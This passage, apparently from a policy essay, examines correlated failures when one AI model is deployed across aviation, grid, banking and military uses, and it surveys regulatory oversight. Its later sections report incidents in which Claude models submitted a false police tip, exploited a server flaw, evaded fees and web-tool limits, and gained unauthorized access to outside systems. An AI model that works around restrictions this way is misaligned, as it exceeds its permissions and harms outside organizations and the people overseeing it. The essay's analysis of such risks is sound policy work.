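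The vendor could combine the two approaches, starting with core claims on version identity, security and defect notice. The assumptions behind these claims are short, and a deployer can check most of them from a signature, a configuration file and a contract. Results about errors could stay in the library until a deployer showed that its own inputs resembled the test inputs. In the example, the bank could use the claim about units almost at once, and the aircraft maker could use it after repeating the tests on its own hardware. The utility and the army would do better to design systems that don't need the claim.

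## Who checks the vendor, and what if its model fails in every sector at once?

Each sector case covers one deployer's use of the model, so nobody has to consider the model failing at all four deployers on the same day. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault makes several supposedly separate systems fail together. They usually look for such faults inside a single installation, where a flood might reach both the main pump and its backup. A vendor that sells the same weights to an aircraft maker, a utility, a bank and an army creates a similar risk across organizations that otherwise have little to do with one another.

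### Why a backup may not help

The beta-factor model is the simplest way to calculate the effect. If two systems each fail on a fraction q of demands, and a fraction β of those failures comes from a cause they share, then:

chance that both fail ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)²

The first term covers shared failures and the second covers coincidental ones. If the utility runs two independent alarm summarizers that each fail once in 1,000 disturbances, β is zero and they fail together once in a million. If a tenth of the failures have a shared cause, they fail together about once in 10,000, and less than 1 percent of those joint failures are coincidences. Halving each summarizer's failure rate would then cut the joint rate only to about half, compared with a quarter if they were independent.

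Two copies of the same frozen weights, given the same prompt and alarms, would usually make the same mistake, as the two identical units on Ariane 5 did. Their β would be close to 1, and the second copy would add almost no protection.

The four deployers don't act as backups for one another, so the formula doesn't describe them directly. A shared fault bunches failures together without changing their average number. Suppose 100 utilities use the summarizer during a storm that covers half the country, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of a bad summary. That averages one bad summary every ten storms. If the causes are separate, the bad summaries will nearly always come one at a time, and neighboring control rooms can help. If the cause is always shared, hundreds of storms may pass without trouble before all 100 control rooms get a bad summary in the same hour.

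Some sector rules look for common causes of failure, but only within a single aircraft or bank. An aircraft maker's safety assessment must consider whether one fault could disable several systems on the same aircraft. In SR 11-7, the bank regulators asked each bank to consider assumptions or data that could affect several of its models at once. No authority adds up the exposure across banks, let alone across sectors. Even if 40 banks adopt the credit tool and each validates it carefully, all 40 may underrate the same kind of borrower at the same time.

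### Do models from different vendors make the same mistakes?

A deployer could buy its backup from another vendor. This helps, but by less than the different brand names suggest.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares more than 350 models, using two public leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. For multiple-choice questions, its main measure is how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong. This keeps accurate models from looking alike just because both are usually right. On one leaderboard the rate was 60 percent. On questions with four options, two models choosing wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time. Errors were more alike between models that shared a developer or a base architecture, and also between more accurate models. A bank that replaces a weak checking model with a strong one may therefore lose some of the independence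 between the checker and the model it checks.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar pattern in forecasting. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini each answered 568 questions about future events. The correlation between two models' errors was between 0.74 and 0.82, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means the errors rise and fall together exactly. The correlation hardly changed when questions whose answers might have leaked into the training data were left out. At the average correlation of 0.77, and if the models are about equally accurate, combining all three forecasts would reduce the variance of the error by about 15 percent, compared with 67 percent for three independent forecasters.

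The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range for people, but that range comes from earlier research. Forecasting also creates some correlation between errors by itself. If two well-informed forecasters each give an event a 20 percent chance and it happens, both are off by 80 points in the same direction, though neither did anything wrong. A fairer comparison would have people answer the same 568 questions.

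Neither study measures β for balance sheets, but the bank can estimate it from the 8,000 figures in its old loan files. Suppose its present model and a second vendor's model each get 40 figures wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 0.2 figures on average. If both are wrong on 12 figures, β is about 30 percent, and they fail together on one figure in 670 instead of one in 40,000. The bank should also record whether the two models gave the same wrong number, because comparing their answers would not reveal those errors. A conventional check against last year's accounts would probably share fewer errors with either model.

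### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

On July 19, 2024, the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent a small configuration file to Windows computers that ran its Falcon software. The file relied on a template with 21 input fields, but the software supplied only 20. When the software looked for the 21st, it read memory outside its permitted area, and Windows crashed. Tests had missed the mismatch because they accepted any value in that field.

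CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Many of the crashed computers could not download the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand. Microsoft estimated that the file crashed 8.5 million devices, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines. Delta Air Lines canceled about 7,000 flights over several days, and bank customers in several countries had trouble logging in or paying. The insurance company Parametrix estimated the direct losses of Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion, including $1.15 billion in banking and $860 million at airlines.

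CrowdStrike's customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind on the Falcon program, but this gave careful customers little protection because CrowdStrike sent the configuration files to everyone at once, regardless of that setting. It has since introduced staged releases and given customers more control over the files. A hosted AI model has the same weakness, because even if a deployer insists on frozen weights, the vendor can still change the content filter or the standing instructions around them.

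Different update schedules would partly protect the four customers in the example. A bad new version would reach the military within weeks but might not reach the aircraft for a year, by which time someone would probably have found the fault. Slow updates don't protect against a fault that has been in the weights since the first release. A language model can also fail less visibly than Falcon did. People notice a crashed computer within seconds, but an omitted alarm or a misread loan guarantee could go unnoticed for months.

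A shared model can also become unavailable for reasons unrelated to its quality. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5, which the company had released days earlier. B2B News' *Anthropic suspends AI models after US security warning* (2026) reports that the company responded by disabling that model and Mythos 5 for all customers. Few deployers could have depended on models that new. An equally abrupt suspension of an older model could have sent loan officers and control-room staff back to manual work the same day.

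### Who has power over the vendor?

Europe has gone furthest in finance. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, the EU's financial supervisory authorities designate technology suppliers that are critical to the sector. A lead overseer can demand documents, inspect a supplier's premises and recommend changes. A supplier that withholds information can face daily penalties of up to 1 percent of its average daily worldwide turnover for up to six months. The recommendations do not bind the supplier, but as a last resort national supervisors can order banks to suspend or end their use of it. The first list, from November 2025, named 19 suppliers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but no company whose main business was AI models.

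In the United Kingdom, the Treasury designates suppliers as critical to finance, and the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority oversee them. Under rules that took effect in January 2025, a designated supplier must test how it would cope with severe disruption and report major incidents to the regulators and its financial customers. The regulators can give it binding directions and, in serious cases, bar it from supplying financial firms.

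In the US, an older law, the Bank Service Company Act, lets bank regulators examine certain services that an outside company performs for a bank, as if the bank did the work itself. A vendor could dispute whether drafting credit assessments is one of those services. Bank supervisors can rely on what they learn under any of these three regimes, but they would learn mostly about security and resilience, and a supplier that never has an outage can still sell a model that misreads balance sheets. Supervisors also have no established way to pass their findings to the FAA or NERC.

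The EU's AI Act regulates the model itself across civilian sectors. Since August 2, 2025, a vendor placing a new general-purpose model on the EU market has had to give documentation to companies that intend to build the model into their own AI systems. The documentation must help these companies understand the model's capabilities and limits, and cover its intended tasks, the maximum size of its inputs, and the type and origin of its training data. Vendors have until August 2, 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. Vendors of the most capable models must also test for systemic risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

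The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can test a model itself, require the vendor to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Systemic risks are large-scale harms, such as help with making chemical weapons, so these tests reveal little about missing alarms. The documentation is more useful to the four deployers. An American utility probably has no right to demand it, but a vendor that sells in Europe has already written it and could easily share it. The act does not cover systems used only for military purposes.

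US federal testing depends on the vendor's consent. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models by agreement with their developers, and an executive order of June 2, 2026 added a second voluntary process. The order authorizes the National Security Agency to decide when a system counts as a "covered frontier model" and to set up a way for developers to submit such models for independent review before release (Klare, 2026, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*). It asks companies to give the government up to 30 days for this review (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*).

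Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) points out that the order gave the government no authority to approve or block a release. The government had other powers, which it used against Anthropic less than two weeks later. The administration had finished the review framework by August 3, but CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that the White House official who confirmed this gave no details about it. A bank examiner can hardly rely on a test without knowing what it measured. The review also has a narrow purpose. Klare traces the order partly to Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding flaws in software that attackers could use it to break into sensitive systems. A model that poses no such danger could still misjudge which alarm matters.

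The order calls for an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" where government and industry would work together to find and repair software vulnerabilities, and this might be useful across sectors. If the clearinghouse also accepted reports of model errors, such as units lost from long tables, a warning from the army could reach the bank without passing through the vendor.

On September 29, President Trump and six AI companies signed a separate accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. According to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026), the companies agreed to have independent auditors assess whether their systems work as the designers intended. For the utility, that test is wrong, or at least incomplete, because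 the designers never had its control room in mind. Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools. A sector regulator could use the audits as background if the companies shared them, but the accord does not give it a right to see them.

### Would the four deployers hear about a fault?

An incident in 2026 shows how slowly news of a fault can travel. On July 18, during an automated exercise, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it filled in a form indicating that it might have information about one of them. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days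 later. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the authorities criticized the delay.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, 2026, groups Claude's unintended actions into four types. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a token or fee that protected some data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web tool. The company says the cases it has found so far had minimal real-world impact. It attributes most of them to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't finish a task.

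Suppose the model in the four-customer example had the same tendency. The bank would have good reason to worry if it had let the credit tool look up company records online, because the model might get around a registry's fee. The finding would matter much less for the cruise-level adviser, which has fixed data feeds and no web tool. Each deployer would have to be told about the problem before it could judge how much it mattered.

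| Deployer | Does a rule ensure that someone tells it? | Must it act once it knows? |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft maker | Partly. Its quality system must include a way for suppliers to report parts that turn out not to meet its requirements, but the finding may not breach any of them | Only if the fault makes the aircraft unsafe, no longer meets the approved design or causes an event it must report to the FAA |
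| Utility | Partly. Its CIP-013 plan must cover how the vendor reports security incidents and vulnerabilities, but the standard does not bind the vendor | Within the CIP-007 deadlines if the vendor releases a security patch for a system in scope |
| Bank | Rarely. A service provider must notify a bank of a computer-security incident that disrupts a covered service for four hours or more, and nothing here did | No fixed deadline, though ignoring a known fault could be an unsafe practice |
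| Military program | Only if its contract requires it | If the finding meets the program's own criteria for retesting, or if a fix needs approval under NSPM-11 |

No rule in the table would have guaranteed that any of the four heard about this tendency. They could all have read the public report, but Anthropic published it voluntarily. The company also withheld the names of the organizations involved and some details of each case, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Withholding these details was reasonable, but it would make it harder for a deployer to reproduce the behavior in its own application. Anthropic briefed the White House on the cases that involved government websites and notified each agency concerned. That helped the owners of the websites, but not the other organizations running the same model.

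Public incident databases are a poor substitute for direct notice from the vendor. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in an incident monitor, describes earlier cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth case, from January. The company's first search had covered about 141,000 transcripts but left out the set containing the January case. A wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. A deployer relying on the database entry as it stood at the start of September would have missed the fourth case.

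The most direct remedy would be a law requiring the vendor to warn every deployer of a reproducible fault by a fixed deadline, even if the fault has not caused an outage. Britain's rule for critical financial suppliers comes closest, but it covers only one sector and focuses on disruption. Until such a law exists, each deployer has to negotiate this requirement into its contract, and a mid-sized utility may not have the bargaining power to do so.

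### One central evaluator or several?

A central evaluator could hire specialists in training, interpretability and attacks on models, while six regional grid auditors and dozens of state bank regulators could not all do the same. It might also get access to the model's weights, which a single bank would never get. But it would know little about alarm lists, and it could not tell whether loan officers read the drafts they sign. NERC and the bank supervisors know their industries well but have less experience with language models, so each side would need the other's help even to write a good test.

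Central evaluation would save the most work on questions that have the same answer in every sector. The vendor's 48 rounds of assurance take 480 working days a year. Suppose six of the ten days in each round go to the same questions about the weights and training data in all four sectors. If one evaluator asked those questions once per monthly release, they would take 72 days a year, and the sectors' own questions would take another 192. The total would be 264 days, a little over half the original, and one support team could almost manage it.

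The drawback is that everyone would depend on the same evaluator. Suppose any evaluator, central or not, has a 10 percent chance of missing a dangerous fault. Four independent evaluators would all miss it only once in 10,000 times. But evaluators can share weaknesses, such as relying on the same AI judge or public benchmark. If a shared weakness caused half of each one's misses, all four would miss the fault about once in 20 times. They would then be only twice as good as the central evaluator, at up to four times the cost. Even that advantage disappears if the regulator that finds the fault doesn't tell the others.

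Evaluators do make mistakes with wide effects. All four of the earlier incidents happened during cybersecurity tests that one outside partner built for Anthropic. Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body with considerable expertise, also reported unsanctioned behavior by an AI agent during its own tests of Claude Mythos 5.

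The central evaluator should assess the model itself, and each sector regulator should decide whether a particular use is acceptable. The sectors should also keep some tests that the central evaluator neither designs nor grades, such as replays of the utility's recorded disturbances and the bank's old loan files. Operators and loan officers can mark the right answers without an AI judge, so these tests are less likely to miss the same faults as the central evaluator's tests. The evaluator would also need an up-to-date list of who runs which version and the authority to warn all of them, because a fault that the bank finds may already be present in the utility's control room.
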